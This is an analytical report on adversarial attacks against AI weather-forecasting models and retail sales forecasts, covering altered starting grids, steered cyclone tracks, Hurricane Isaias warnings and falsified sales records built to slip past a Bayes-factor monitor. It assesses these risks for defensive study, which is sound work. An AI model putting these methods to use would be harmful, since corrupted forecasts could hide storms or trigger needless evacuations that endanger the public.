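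The noise tests help measure the effect of instrument errors, but they can't rule out a successful attack. In the weighted-sum model earlier, the advantage of a chosen change over a random one grew with the square root of the number of inputs. GenCast's two input grids hold about 10 million values, so a chosen change would have about 3,200 times the effect of a random one if all the values mattered equally. Many matter less than others, so the real ratio is probably smaller, but it could still be large enough for a model to withstand noise but fail under attack.

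### Moving a cyclone's track

Weather services use separate software to find cyclones in a forecast and draw their tracks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) attacked the forecasting model and the tracking software together, using Google's GraphCast for the forecast and TempestExtremes for the track. TempestExtremes applies fixed rules and has no gradients to guide an attack, so they trained a neural network to imitate it.

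One version of the attack alters the finished forecast before it reaches the tracking program, so the attacker needs access to the forecast itself. Deng and colleagues counted an attack as a success if at least half of the positions on the false track lay within one or two degrees of the attacker's target. It succeeded for 56 per cent of targets in three-day forecasts and 75 per cent in nine-and-a-half-day forecasts for ten major storms.

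The other version alters the two grids that GraphCast starts from. It hit 65 per cent of targets for the same ten storms, compared with 4 per cent for the best rival method. About 24 per cent of the tracks it produced were false alarms that didn't follow any target.

These success rates depend on letting the attacker change each input value by up to three standard deviations, far more than in the attack on GenCast. The altered winds and pressures stayed within the range seen in 285 real cyclones, but some altered pressure levels in the upper atmosphere were about 770 metres higher than any in those data, so a simple range check would detect them.

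Distance also limits the attack. For Hurricane Zeta in 2020, Deng and colleagues tried four false tracks. The attack succeeded when the false track was on average 180 or 240 kilometres from the original, but failed at 480 and 755 kilometres. Even at 755 kilometres, it removed the original track from the forecast. Hiding a storm may therefore be easier than moving it to a chosen place.

Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, also steered cyclone tracks in an operational version of GraphCast. But the attacked forecasts had unrealistically blurred temperature, pressure and wind patterns around the storm. An expert might spot the blurring in the full forecast, but it would not be visible to someone who saw only the track.

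### Could one satellite do it?

Imgrund and colleagues argue that someone who controlled a single weather satellite, such as its operator or an intruder at a ground station, could carry out their attack. But their experiments changed the assimilated grid, which no satellite operator controls directly.

An attacker would have to work out which false readings produce the chosen pattern in the grid after assimilation has blended them with other observations and the background. The grid includes wind, temperature and humidity at many heights, but one satellite doesn't measure all of these equally well, and other satellites pass over the same places. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that their small budget for changes allows for it. Limiting the size of the changes doesn't show that a satellite could create the right pattern.

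False observations can change the grid of values that a forecast starts from. Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, gave an AI-based assimilation method invented temperatures for a few points high above the Tibetan Plateau, up to 5 degrees too warm or too cold. The starting grid shifted in the same direction as these errors and roughly in proportion to them, and the shift spread to nearby points without observations. Outside the region, the typical change stayed below about 0.08 degrees. The effect on the forecast faded over ten days but didn't disappear. Seo and colleagues weren't looking for changes that would grow, so an attacker who did might affect the forecast more.

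The budget is a rough estimate. About 100 satellites supply data to the European weather centre, ECMWF, so Imgrund and colleagues assume that the average satellite accounts for about 1 per cent of the total observation error. Observation error is usually larger than background error, so they consider 0.25 per cent of the background error a cautious limit. But some satellites matter much more than others, and a satellite's share of the error doesn't measure its influence on the grid. If the typical change is really 7 per cent of the background error, it is below the 1 per cent limit only when measured as variance, since 0.07² is about 0.5 per cent.

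Knowing the model is the easiest condition to meet, because the developers of GenCast, GraphCast and other leading models have published their parameters. Without them, an attacker would have to learn about the model from its published forecasts, which, like a grid operator's, come out too rarely for a query attack. If a weather service retrained a public model on its own data, the attacker's copy would match it less closely. Inputs that Ueyama and colleagues designed for GenCast also produced the false forecast in GraphCast in their Indian and Brazilian examples, but to a much lesser extent in a Japanese one.

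The attacker must also act before knowing the exact starting grid. Imgrund and colleagues suggest predicting it from earlier grids, but their published algorithm takes the actual grids as inputs. All these experiments also used ERA5, a reanalysis that appears about five days late, as Seo and colleagues point out, so live forecasts have to start from other grids. AI models trained on ERA5 generally handle those grids less well. An attacker could use a live grid instead, but the results might differ.

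Finally, weather services regularly replace their forecasts. If a new one appears every 12 hours, three more follow a false two-day forecast before the predicted weather is due. Clean observations would start to correct the error in the first of these, so the attacker would have to keep altering the data until someone had acted on the false forecast. Repeated attacks might become easier, because each altered grid also affects the background for the next. They would also give the weather service more chances to notice, although Imgrund and colleagues found that a test of the grid's total noise would rarely catch their attack.

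Together, these conditions make an attack by an outsider with one hacked satellite unlikely. A government that runs several satellites and has its own weather scientists could meet more of them. The experiments show that GenCast would fail if such an attacker put the right pattern into the grid, but they don't show that anyone can put it there.

### A flaw in the model or a chaotic atmosphere?

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in today's weather can lead to large ones later. An attack might work by finding small changes that would grow into a storm in the real atmosphere, or by exploiting a quirk of the AI model. In the first case, a physics-based model that started from the same altered grid would predict the false storm too. In the second, it would probably disagree with the AI forecast, which would help expose the attack.

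AI models are less sensitive than physics-based ones to very small random errors. In a physics-based model, tiny errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, starting with the smallest weather features and spreading to larger ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that this "butterfly effect" is missing from AI models. Small errors still grow exponentially in AI models, so the models are chaotic, but the growth rate doesn't rise as the errors get smaller. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a similar finding for GenCast, which appears to underestimate error growth at the largest and smallest scales.

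Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed something close to it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. An attack on a typical AI model can't be relying on small-scale chaos, because the model doesn't reproduce it.

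Work on improving forecasts gives more direct evidence. Researchers can use the same slopes as an attacker to find changes to the starting grid that make a past forecast more accurate. In this way, Vonich and Hakim cut the error of GraphCast's ten-day forecasts by an average of 86 per cent across 732 starting times, according to their later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). When they gave the improved grids to Pangu-Weather, the largest drop in average error was 21 per cent, on day 4.

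If the changes had only corrected mistakes in the starting grid, both models should have improved by similar amounts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) therefore interprets the changes as a mixture of real corrections to that grid and compensation for GraphCast's own errors. An attack that uses the same slopes probably contains a similar mixture, though the proportions could differ because the attacker wants a false forecast.

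Vonich and Hakim then kept a change to the grid only if it helped both models, and made small adjustments to GraphCast's parameters to account for the rest. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 to 10 per cent. An attacker could likewise keep only the changes that mislead several models. Those changes might also be more likely to mislead a physics-based model.

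The GenCast attack seems to exploit a quirk in the model. Ueyama and colleagues found that its changes were largest high in the atmosphere, although the heavy rain in question depends mainly on conditions lower down. In some cases, the rain vanished from the forecast instead of moving elsewhere. Their own method, which guides GenCast's denoising instead of altering the grid directly, moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas and transferred better to GraphCast. The first attack's reliance on a quirk is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a patient attacker could use the more realistic method.

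Evidence also suggests that AI models have learned some of the atmosphere's real sensitivities. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) cites a study of the European storm Xynthia, in which an AI model's slopes over 36 hours closely resembled those from a physics-based model. The paper's own experiment used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks. Deliberately chosen changes to the starting grid made a heat wave 3.7°C hotter than the hottest of 75 ordinary forecasts.

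Small, deliberately chosen changes can also alter the forecasts of physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim describe how meteorologists in the 1990s calculated the small changes to a starting grid that would most reduce the error of a two-day forecast. The changes reduced that error but often made the first 12 hours worse, and researchers later concluded that they weren't reliable corrections of the starting grid.

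The most informative test would be to run a physics-based model from a grid altered to fool GenCast. Ueyama and colleagues leave this to future work and explain that it is difficult because a physics-based model needs its starting winds, temperatures and pressures to be in balance, and changes that upset the balance may die out quickly. The evidence so far suggests that the attacks exploit real sensitivities to some extent, but that much of their strength comes from quirks of individual models.

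### Forecasting straight from observations

Some newer AI models, such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, skip the usual assimilation step and learn to forecast directly from satellite and ground observations. *HealDA* (2026) describes a halfway approach, in which one neural network turns observations into a starting grid and a separate AI model makes the forecast.

A model that is differentiable from the raw observations to the forecast would remove the biggest obstacle to the satellite attack, which is working out how to get a chosen pattern through assimilation. FuXiWeather2 is such a model, so anyone with its parameters could calculate how each satellite reading affects tomorrow's forecast for a given city. Imgrund and colleagues expect their method to work directly on observations in such systems.

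Some of these models, including HealDA, also use no background forecast. In the earlier temperature example, the background limited the effect of a false one-degree change to 0.2 degrees. A model without a background has to learn from its training data how much weight to give each instrument, and deliberate tampering is presumably rare in that data. But yesterday's false readings can't affect today's forecast through the background, so an attacker would have to tamper with the readings again for each forecast.

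Users may also get less warning that something is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that models of this kind have so far given no estimate of their own uncertainty. It proposes a way to add one that separates uncertainty in the observations from uncertainty in the model.

The risk is limited for now because these models are less accurate than the best physics-based forecasts, according to Microsoft's *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026). But the models would allow a much better test of the claim about one satellite. Researchers could attack only one satellite's readings, keeping the changes within that instrument's normal error, and measure how far the forecast moves.

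## From a false forecast to a false or missing warning

In most countries, the weather service compares several forecasts before warning the public, so an attacker would have to mislead the forecasters as well as the model. Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026, is a good case for examining how many checks the forecasters add, because the US National Hurricane Center relied heavily on an AI model to predict it.

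### Hurricane Isaias, from first signal to landfall

A week before Isaias formed, Google DeepMind's model showed that a cyclone could develop, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that physics-based models then tended to predict a weaker, slower storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models tended to predict a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or Florida.

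The center's forecasters followed DeepMind. In their first advisory, on Tuesday 6 October, they predicted that a storm that didn't yet have a name would become a Category 2 hurricane. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the center's director, Michael Brennan, explains that the physics-based models were inconsistent and the AI models had proved fairly reliable.

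The National Hurricane Center issues hurricane watches and warnings, while state and local officials decide on evacuations. WLRN's *Hurricane Watches issued as Isaias heads towards northern Gulf Coast* (2026) reported that watches were in place by 7 October. That night an Air Force plane dropped an instrument into the storm and measured winds averaging 76 knots (141 km/h) near the surface, so the center upgraded Isaias to a hurricane. The center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) records that at 4 a.m. on 8 October the AI tracks still lay east of the physics-based ones. The official track stayed closest to DeepMind's average and to a corrected blend of models, the center's two best guides that year.

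By then a hurricane warning covered more than 300 kilometres of coast. The National Hurricane Center typically issues a warning 36 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, according to the advisory in NewsRadio WIOD's *4 PM CDT* (2026). By Friday morning, parts of seven Florida counties had evacuation orders, many schools and airports had closed, and about 16,000 utility workers were standing by (WXXI News' *'Life-threatening' Isaias pummels the Florida Gulf Coast* (2026)). At 8:30 that evening, radar showed the storm's centre crossing the coast near Destin (National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Public Advisory Update* (2026)).

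The forecasters had chosen well. Three days before landfall, DeepMind's model predicted its time to within a few hours, while the main American and European physics-based ensembles predicted it at least 24 hours too late and too far west.

That success also weakens one defence against an attack, checking an AI forecast against physics-based models. During Isaias the two kinds of model disagreed for days without any attack, and the forecasters were right to trust the AI. Disagreement between DeepMind's model and other AI models would have been a better sign of tampering, since the European and American AI models also pointed east.

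Warning areas are long because even good forecasts miss. The track published at 4 a.m. on 8 October put the storm about 110 kilometres from its actual position at landfall. Destin was still inside the warned area, which extended about 100 kilometres further east. If a false forecast had moved the whole area 100 kilometres west, Destin would have been at its edge. A shift of 240 kilometres, which Deng and colleagues achieved in their simulated attack on the forecast for Hurricane Zeta, would have left Destin well outside.

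### AI and physics-based models in late 2026

The main European and American weather centres now run AI models daily, and all still run their physics-based models. ECMWF, the European centre, introduced a single AI forecast called AIFS in February 2025 and an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July, to run "side by side" with its physics-based system, IFS (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026.

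NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, followed in December 2025 with its own AI-driven global weather models. One of the new systems combines an AI ensemble with the older physics-based ensemble, and in early tests the combination consistently beat either ensemble alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

| Centre | AI models | Physics-based models | How they fit together |
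|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS (single and ensemble) | IFS | Both run daily and share a starting grid |
| NOAA | AIGFS, AIGEFS | GFS, GEFS | HGEFS combines the two ensembles |
| National Hurricane Center | Google DeepMind, ECMWF and NOAA models | IFS, GFS and others | Forecasters blend them by judgement; some automatic blends include DeepMind |

ECMWF (2026) says it keeps the physics-based system because nothing else can yet supply all the forecast products its users need at the required resolution, and because standalone AI systems aren't "operationally proven". AIFS also needs the starting grid that the physics-based system produces through data assimilation.

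Comparing the two models might not reveal a false pattern that an attacker got into this shared grid, because both would start from the same error. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google fine-tuned its cyclone model on ECMWF's starting grids, so that model may also be exposed. NOAA's physics-based model is a more independent check because it starts from NOAA's own grid, although NOAA and ECMWF use many of the same satellites.

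ECMWF's May upgrade also showed how sensitive an AI model can be to changes in that grid. New assimilation methods made the grid more accurate, but AIFS forecasts became significantly worse until ECMWF retrained the model on the new grids. This wasn't an attack, and ECMWF had measured the drop in accuracy, whereas an attacker who altered the forecast for one city on one day would leave much less evidence.

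Outsiders can study models closely related to the one the hurricane forecasters use, because Google published the parameters of two versions in August 2026 (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). Press accounts differ on whether the center used one of these or a newer version for Isaias.

### What agreement within an ensemble is worth

Google now runs 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone. If hurricane-force winds reach a town in 150 of them, the forecast gives that town a 15 per cent chance of such winds. Forecasters also look at the spread between models. In August 2026, that spread left the National Hurricane Center with slightly below-average confidence in the track of the Pacific storm Iselle.

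However, the ensemble's spread may not reveal an altered starting grid. All members of ECMWF's AI ensemble start from the same grid (ECMWF), so a false storm added to that grid could appear in most of them. Forecasters might then become more confident in the false storm because the members agree closely.

The probabilities are imperfect even without an attack. Chalumeau and colleagues compared Google's newer ensemble with ECMWF's physics-based one on storms from 2025. Google's was more accurate at placing 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score, but it underestimated peak winds and its stated uncertainty didn't match its errors.

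Their study included only storms that happened, so it can't show how often these models predict storms that never form. A forecaster who sees a suspicious storm in a forecast would want to know that rate. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, warn that testing only on extreme events can reward a model for predicting too many of them. Their benchmark therefore adds borderline cases for heat waves, freezes and severe thunderstorms, but not yet for cyclones.

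### Inventing a storm and hiding one

Forecasters look for an invented storm on satellite images and, if it seems close enough to the United States, planes go to measure it. By the predicted day, everyone can see that there is no storm.

When a forecast leaves out a storm, nobody has a reason to look for one. But once a hurricane exists, satellites show it whatever the model predicts, so an attacker could only hide where it will go or how strong it will become. It is easier to hide a storm that hasn't formed yet, or an event such as a heat wave that doesn't have a visible centre moving towards land.

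An attacker may need to mislead only one trusted model to start preparations for a false disaster. Hiding a storm would require misleading most of the models that forecasters trust, because one forecast of calm probably won't cancel a warning if the others still show danger. Something similar nearly happened in Florida without an attack, when the physics-based forecasts put Isaias too far west, too weak and too late, but the AI models still showed the danger.

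The center updates its forecasts every six hours, and Brennan told KJZZ in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that human forecasters also keep the forecast consistent when models jump between runs. One altered run would therefore have less effect than several in a row.

That caution has lessened as the models have improved. The center used to raise its forecasts of a storm's strength in steps. In 2025, when Hurricane Melissa's winds were still 80 mph, the center relied largely on DeepMind's model to predict that the storm would reach Category 5. The forecast was right and came almost three days before the storm reached Jamaica. But a corrupted model could now also change the official forecast sooner.

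### How much time is left to correct an error

The time available to correct a false forecast is the time until the storm arrives minus the time people need to prepare. Suppose an evacuation takes 24 hours. If a false forecast hides a storm that is 72 hours away, the center has 48 hours, or eight regular updates, to find the error in time for everyone to evacuate. If the storm is 36 hours away, the center has two updates, and if it is 24 hours away, the center has none.

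A false forecast of a storm does more harm as the predicted landfall approaches. A week ahead, agencies mostly check plans and supplies, and they lose little by stopping. Two days ahead, towns may start closing schools and moving hospital patients.

Observations are most informative in the last day before landfall, when radar, aircraft and tide gauges measure the storm. They would expose a badly wrong forecast position, though strength is harder to predict. WLRN's *First hurricane of season threatens northern Gulf Coast* (2026) reported on 8 October, when planes were already flying through Isaias, that the official forecast was for landfall as a minimal Category 1. Isaias came ashore the next day as a Category 2.

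Tornado warnings give people only minutes of notice. Forecasters base these warnings mainly on radar and spotter reports, so a corrupted global forecast would have little direct influence on them.

### What each mistake costs

If an attack hides a storm from the forecast, people lose the benefit of early warning, which seems to be large. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026) cites figures suggesting that 24 hours' notice can cut damage by 30 per cent, and that countries with effective warning systems have disaster death rates one-sixth of those elsewhere. The second figure probably overstates the effect of warnings, because those countries also tend to have stronger buildings and better hospitals.

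A correct warning can also fail to prompt action in time. In January 2026 the South African Weather Service issued its highest alert before severe floods, but evacuations around Kruger National Park began only after the flooding had started. An attack that hid that forecast would have made less difference than an attack that hid one people acted on.

Needless evacuations cost money and sometimes kill people. In *One million dollars per mile?* (2003), the economist John Whitehead estimated that evacuating North Carolina's ocean counties would cost households between about $1 million and $50 million, depending on the storm and the evacuation policy. Before Hurricane Rita in 2005, more than 100 people died in the evacuation of the Houston area, including 23 from a nursing home whose bus caught fire. The storm came ashore further east. Some evacuees would have been in danger if they had stayed,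 so not all of those deaths resulted from needless evacuation, but they show that a false hurricane forecast could lead to deaths if it caused a large city to evacuate.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes in places with different false-alarm rates. Allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the local false-alarm ratio increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. This is the best evidence that false alarms can cause deaths, but the study didn't observe whether people had ignored warnings.

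Surveys of behaviour give mixed results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they didn't accurately perceive how common false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and how people responded. For hurricanes, Dow and Cutter (1998) found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether South Carolina residents evacuated.

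One invented tornado warning would barely change the share of false alarms, which is already about three-quarters in the US. Hurricane warnings are much rarer in any one place, so one mistake could be more memorable. But many people under a correct hurricane warning never experience hurricane-force winds. On the afternoon of 8 October, those winds reached at most 30 kilometres from the centre of Isaias, enough to cover about a fifth of the warned coast, although forecasters expected the wind field to widen. The immediate cost of a false evacuation is therefore easier to establish than any lasting loss of trust.

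### Aid released by a forecast

Some humanitarian programmes agree in advance to pay when a forecast passes a threshold, so that help arrives before the disaster. Before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

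An automatic payment avoids the delay of waiting for officials to decide, but it also removes a chance for someone to notice that the forecast looks wrong. A tiny change in the forecast can also determine whether the money is paid. Suppose a programme pays when at least half of a 51-member ensemble predicts a severe flood. If 26 members do, the probability is 51 per cent and the money goes out. If an attacker changes one of them, the probability falls to 49 per cent and nobody gets paid, even though a forecaster would treat the two forecasts as practically the same.

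The Bangladesh programme had a safeguard against false payments. An early alert from the global flood forecasting system GloFAS started preparations, but the payment depended on a later forecast from Bangladesh's own flood centre. An attacker would have had to mislead both forecasts to trigger a false payment, but only one to block a real payment.

False payments also do a different kind of harm from false evacuations. If the flood had not come, about $1.2 million would still have reached poor households, but the programme might have had no money left for a real flood later that year. Insurance that pays automatically based on measured weather has a different weak point, discussed in the section after next.

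### Countries that rely on one imported model

In February 2026 Ndlovu's research group launched an AI forecasting service for South Africa that cost less than $1,800 a month to run. It takes its starting grid from NOAA, runs a single NVIDIA AI model, stores the result in a database and sends local forecasts to users by WhatsApp. The design lets several countries use the same database.

That makes forecasts much cheaper, but it removes most of the comparisons forecasters used for Isaias. If the starting grid or the stored forecast were wrong, the service would have no second model to check it against, and every country using the database would receive the same error.

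South Africa has its own weather service and radars, so its public doesn't depend on this system alone, but many countries have far less. Ndlovu counts 37 weather radars for Africa's 1.2 billion people, against 636 for 1.1 billion people in the United States and the European Union. In 2019, only a fifth of Africa's weather stations met international standards. At these prices, a country could afford to run a second model from a different starting grid, but with so few local measurements, its forecasters would often struggle to tell which forecast was right.

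## Sales forecasts and stock orders

A large retailer makes too many forecasts for people to question each one the way hurricane forecasters did with Isaias. At many retailers, a computer calculates the stock orders and sometimes places them. False sales data could therefore change thousands of orders before anyone noticed, although ordering too little of a product like shampoo does much less harm than failing to forecast a hurricane.

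### From sales records to an order

*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Chinese supermarket chain stocked 73 of its largest stores between 2011 and 2014. Every morning, a computer recommended an order for each product. The computer used ten figures, including average sales over the previous 35 days, the season and the safety stock, which is extra stock kept in case demand is higher than expected. A few hours later, staff saw the recommendations in a spreadsheet, next to the current price, any promotion and the stock in the store and the warehouse. They changed about 10 per cent of the orders and accepted the rest.

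The chain's formula was complicated, but many ordering rules resemble this one:

order = expected sales until the next delivery + safety stock − stock on hand

Suppose a shop expects to sell 20 units a day for three days, wants 15 in reserve and has 40 in stock. It orders 60 + 15 − 40 = 35 units. If false sales records lower the forecast to 16 a day, the order falls to 23, so a 20 per cent cut in the forecast cuts the order by about a third. Hiding sales can also make the stock record too high, because the computer doesn't subtract the units sold. If the record shows 50 units instead of 40, the order falls again, to 13.

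Newer systems use more kinds of data. Amazon used to plan its stock from past sales. Its current model, which makes forecasts for hundreds of millions of products a day, also uses weather patterns and holidays, so a false weather forecast could affect stock orders too. *The Real AI Story in Grocery Is Happening in Forecasting* (Madison, 2026) describes Walmart's digital shelf labels as part of a system that links demand forecasts to both stock and prices. In such a system, a false forecast might change a price, which would change real sales and so affect the next forecast.

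Some retailers have automated many of their stock decisions. According to an Amazon job advert, the company's forecasts influence "hundreds of millions of dollars in automated inventory decisions every week". In Mexico, a Walmart system automatically sends surplus stock to the stores that need it most, which the company says has saved more than $55 million (Walmart, 2025). White-Gaynor, who works for the retail software company Crisp, reports that Dollar General orders fresh produce automatically for more than 7,000 US stores.

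Surveys suggest more limited use of AI in the rest of the industry. In February 2026 the US trade association FMI surveyed 70 food retailers and wholesalers, and 68 per cent of the retailers said they used AI somewhere in their business, up from 47 per cent a year earlier (Grocery Dive (2026)). But only about a third used it for tasks such as pricing, choosing products and replenishment, according to *Taking a practical approach to fresh foods technology* (Haaf (2026)). Neither figure measures how many orders go out without a person's approval. The Chinese chain's 90 per cent is a more direct measure, but it is old and comes from one company whose staff could still change any order.

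### Hiding sales from a supermarket

*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) examines how false sales records affect a stock decision. A simulated supermarket has 70 days of sales figures for one product and must decide how much to stock for the coming weekend, from Friday to Sunday. Its model updates its estimates of the current sales level, trend and weekly pattern every day. The model then gives a probability for each possible number of weekend sales, and the supermarket picks the stock with the highest expected profit, as in the newsvendor problem. With unaltered records, the best stock is 136 units.

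The attacker can falsify the last three weeks of sales figures and wants the supermarket to stock no more than 116 units. Naveiro describes this as a cut of at least 20 per cent, but 116 is only 15 per cent below 136.

The supermarket also runs a monitor that checks whether its model still predicts sales well. Each day, the monitor calculates a Bayes factor, which compares the model with an alternative, such as one that expects larger swings:

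H = probability the usual model gave to today's sales ÷ probability the alternative gave to them

If H is below 1, the alternative predicted the day better. One bad day may be chance, so the monitor also calculates a cumulative figure, V, for the most suspicious run of recent days:

V = H × (yesterday's V or 1, whichever is smaller)

An alarm goes off when V falls below a threshold, say 0.2. If H is 0.5 for three days in a row, V falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, which triggers the alarm on the third day. If H is 0.95 every day for three weeks, V ends at about 0.34 and the alarm does not go off.

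Naveiro compared two ways of choosing the false records. One aimed to bring the best stock down to 116 with the smallest total change. It succeeded, but it triggered the monitor. The other aimed to keep V as high as possible, and it brought the stock down to 116 without an alarm by lowering the recorded sales gradually over three weekends. Each weekend's sales were only slightly below the model's forecast, and the model then lowered its forecast for the next weekend.

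The result suggests that perturbation budgets, which most of the experiments in earlier sections used to represent how hard an attack is to notice, are an unreliable measure of it. A small change that doesn't fit the model's predictions can be easier to spot than a larger one that looks like a slow decline in demand.

The attacker in this experiment knows the supermarket's model, costs, prices, monitor and true sales. Naveiro suggests that an insider might know this much. But the attacker also chooses all three weeks of false records at once, using the true sales for the whole period, and even an insider can't know next week's sales. Naveiro proposes a more realistic version, in which the attacker decides one day at a time, but didn't test it. The experiment also covers only one product and one weekend. A real supermarket could notice that its takings or the stock on its shelves didn't match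 the records.

The damage is small. If the supermarket stocks 116 units instead of 136, it loses at most 20 sales, and fewer if demand is low. An attacker would have to falsify records for many products or stores to do serious harm.

A forecast that is too low can also be hard to detect. If customers want 130 units and the supermarket has 116, it records 116 sales, and the next forecast uses that figure. Bray and colleagues avoided this problem by treating demand as unknown whenever a store's stock was in its lowest tenth. A forecast that is too high is easier to spot because it leaves unsold goods on the shelf.

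Few researchers seem to have attacked retail forecasts since 2021. Zhang and colleagues tested pretrained forecasting models on data that included sales, but they measured forecast error, not the effect on orders. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested attacks on traffic, river flow and birth data. One attack, which required no knowledge of the model, raised the average error on daily US births from 379 to 922. A similar attack might work on sales forecasts, since births and shop sales are both daily counts with a weekly pattern, but the experiment did not include stock decisions.

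### False demand without access to the database

Outsiders can also create misleading data by behaving like customers. OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory*, an entry in a catalogue of automated threats to websites, describes bots that put goods in online baskets and never pay for them, so real customers find that the shop has sold out. Other bots reserve hotel rooms or restaurant tables in the same way.

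How bots and fake orders affect the forecast depends on what the retailer counts. Cloudflare (2020), which sells protection against bots, warns that baskets filled by bots can trigger unnecessary restocking. That could happen if the system reorders whenever available stock runs low. But if the system forecasts from completed sales, the same bots make demand look lower, because they keep real customers from buying. Fake orders inflate the forecast if the system counts orders when they are placed, but not if it later removes cancelled and returned ones.

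Naveiro's other experiment used fake visits to a web page. A company must decide whether to pay 100 for an advert that earns 0.95 per visitor, so it needs about 105 visitors to break even. After 500 time steps, the company forecasts about 80 visitors at step 550, so it should not buy the advert. The attacker adds a few fake visits during the last 20 steps, which pushes the forecast above 105 without triggering the monitor.

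The attack works partly because the model projects recent growth into the future. Raising the estimated growth by just over half a visit per step adds about 25 visits to a forecast 50 steps ahead. An attacker can create fake visits without access to the company's records, but this one knew the model and the monitor. An outsider would have to guess how many visits to add.

Attackers could also use social media. Walmart has a tool that tracks online searches and posts to find new trends, and its teams then use generative AI to design products that can reach stores in as little as six weeks. Coordinated fake posts might create a false trend, although the teams would have a chance to question it before making anything.

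### Buyers who order more than they need

Business customers have a stronger reason to exaggerate demand when a product is scarce. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 units and two shops each need 100. If the manufacturer divides its stock in proportion to orders, each shop gets 50. If one shop orders 200, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. If both order 200, each gets 50 again, but the manufacturer receives orders for 400 units when the shops need only 200.

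*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how orders for Hewlett-Packard's LaserJet III printers surged when the company couldn't make enough and rationed them. Its managers couldn't tell how many of the orders were genuine. Many resellers cancelled once the rationing ended, and the company lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary factory capacity.

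A seller may have little immediate reason to question a forecast that is too high, because inflated orders can make the company look successful for a while. Phone distributors who feared a shortage ordered far too much from Motorola towards the end of 1994, and Motorola reported record quarterly earnings in January 1995. Its share price fell almost 10 per cent when investors realised that the distributors had more phones than they could sell.

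In the 1980s, buyers of memory chips placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Chip makers faced the risk of such duplicate orders again in early 2026, when demand from AI companies made memory scarce. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix began asking customers to say who would use the chips and whether they really needed so many, according to La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia.

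Exaggerated requests can also mislead people who plan electricity grids. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* reports that British applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, and data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the rise. It argues that developers aren't necessarily being deceptive, because anyone who waits may lose their place. Most buyers in these cases wanted a larger share of a scarce product, not to corrupt a forecast, but a supplier who mistakes their orders for real demand will still make too much.

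### How errors grow along a supply chain

Small changes in sales can cause large changes in orders further up a supply chain. Procter & Gamble noticed this with Pampers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied moderately, but distributors' orders varied more, and the company's orders for materials varied even more. Lee and colleagues explain that this "bullwhip effect" can occur even when every company acts sensibly, because each one treats its customers' orders as a sign of future demand.

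Suppose sales have been 100 units a week for a long time. The shops, the wholesaler and the manufacturer each keep five weeks of forecast demand in stock, and each week they move their forecasts one-fifth of the way towards their latest sales figure. Each orders as much as it sold, plus or minus the change in the stock it wants to keep. Then someone raises one week's recorded shop sales from 100 to 110. The shops raise their forecast by 2 and want 10 more units in stock, so they order 110 + 10 = 120.

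| | Recorded sales | Shops' order | Wholesaler's order | Manufacturer's order for materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week with false sales | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| Following week | 100 | 98 | 92 | 76 |

If an attacker falsely raises the recorded sales of every shop by 10 per cent, the manufacturer's order rises by 80 per cent and then falls to well below normal. If the attacker changes the records of only one of 100 equal shops, the wholesaler combines that shop's order with the other 99, and the manufacturer's order rises by only 0.8 per cent. A retailer that forecasts for all its shops with one central system is more vulnerable.

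Companies can reduce the bullwhip effect by sharing sales figures, so that a manufacturer forecasts from what shoppers bought rather than what wholesalers ordered. Lee and colleagues report that IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple required their resellers to do this. But a false sales record would then reach every company that relies on the shared figures.

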